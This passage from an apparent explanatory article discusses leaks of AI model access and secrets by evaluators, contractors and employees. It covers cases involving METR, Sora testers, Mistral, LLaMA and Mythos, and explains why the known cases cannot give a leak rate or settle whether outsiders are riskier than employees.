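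Only criminal law applied to these attackers, and it did not stop them from trying. The reward may have done more good than the law. A security researcher who feared a lawsuit for examining METR's website might not have reported the bug. METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems and hired a security lead.

### No deliberate leak by an evaluator in these cases

No third-party safety evaluator is publicly known to have leaked on purpose in any of the ten cases. The table isn't a complete list, so such a leak could have happened without appearing in it. METR appears in two rows because attackers targeted it.

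METR was also an outside contact in the dispute over OpenAI's firings, and it declined to discuss the matter with NPR. In its public statements, OpenAI blames its own employees and doesn't accuse METR of passing anything on. The following month, OpenAI announced a new assessment by METR, which it probably wouldn't have done if it believed METR had leaked its secrets.

The outsiders who passed something on had very different roles. The Sora testers were artists, the Mistral leaker worked for a customer, and the Mythos login belonged to a contractor. The person who leaked LLaMA may well have been an academic, since Meta was giving the weights to researchers. An evaluator whose work depends on several developers has more to lose than most of these people did, which is a reason to expect fewer leaks from evaluators. There are too few cases here to test that expectation.

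### Why the cases don't give a leak rate

Calculating a leak rate requires knowing how many people had access, which developers don't usually publish. The number of organisations is a poor substitute, because each may give access to many people. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the 40 companies.

Leak counts don't show whether outsiders are riskier than employees unless the number of people with access in each group is also known. Suppose the public knows of four leaks by employees and two by outsiders. If 4,000 employees and 500 outsiders had access, the rates would be 0.1% for employees and 0.4% for outsiders. If 4,000 outsiders had access instead, their rate would be 0.05%, half that of employees.

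Undetected leaks distort the comparison further. Suppose developers notice half the leaks by employees, who use company laptops, but only a tenth of those by outsiders. Four known leaks by employees would then mean about eight in total, and two by outsiders would mean about 20.

Judging by the table, organisations are not very good at noticing their own leaks. Only three of the ten cases came to light through an organisation's own monitoring or investigation, and one of those took METR three weeks. The others depended on a reporter, a tip-off or someone publishing the material. If a researcher quietly sold a training method to a rival, there might be no such clue. The table has no case of a researcher taking remembered knowledge to a rival, perhaps because this is rare or because nobody can detect it. These cases therefore cannot show whether NDAs and conflict-of-interest checks prevent such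 transfers.

The table also depends on what companies and evaluators choose to disclose. METR accounts for two of the ten rows largely because it published a detailed report on itself. Before publishing the report, it showed it to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor changes to the wording. An evaluator that had suffered worse attacks and said nothing would not appear in the table. OpenAI has kept its evidence secret, so its 2026 firings could count as three leaks or none.

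If 100 evaluators had access for a year and none leaked, that would be weak evidence that each evaluator's chance of leaking was below 2%, even if developers could detect every leak. With a 2% chance each, there would still be about a 13% chance that none of them leaked (0.98 to the power of 100).

Hurel and colleagues think that perceived security risks may already play a significant role in holding back outside evaluation. Developers could get better evidence for deciding how much access to give by confidentially telling a shared body, such as the Frontier Model Forum, how many leaks they have noticed and how many people hold each kind of access. The figures would miss undetected leaks, but they would show whether the leaks developers notice come more often from outsiders than from employees with similar access.
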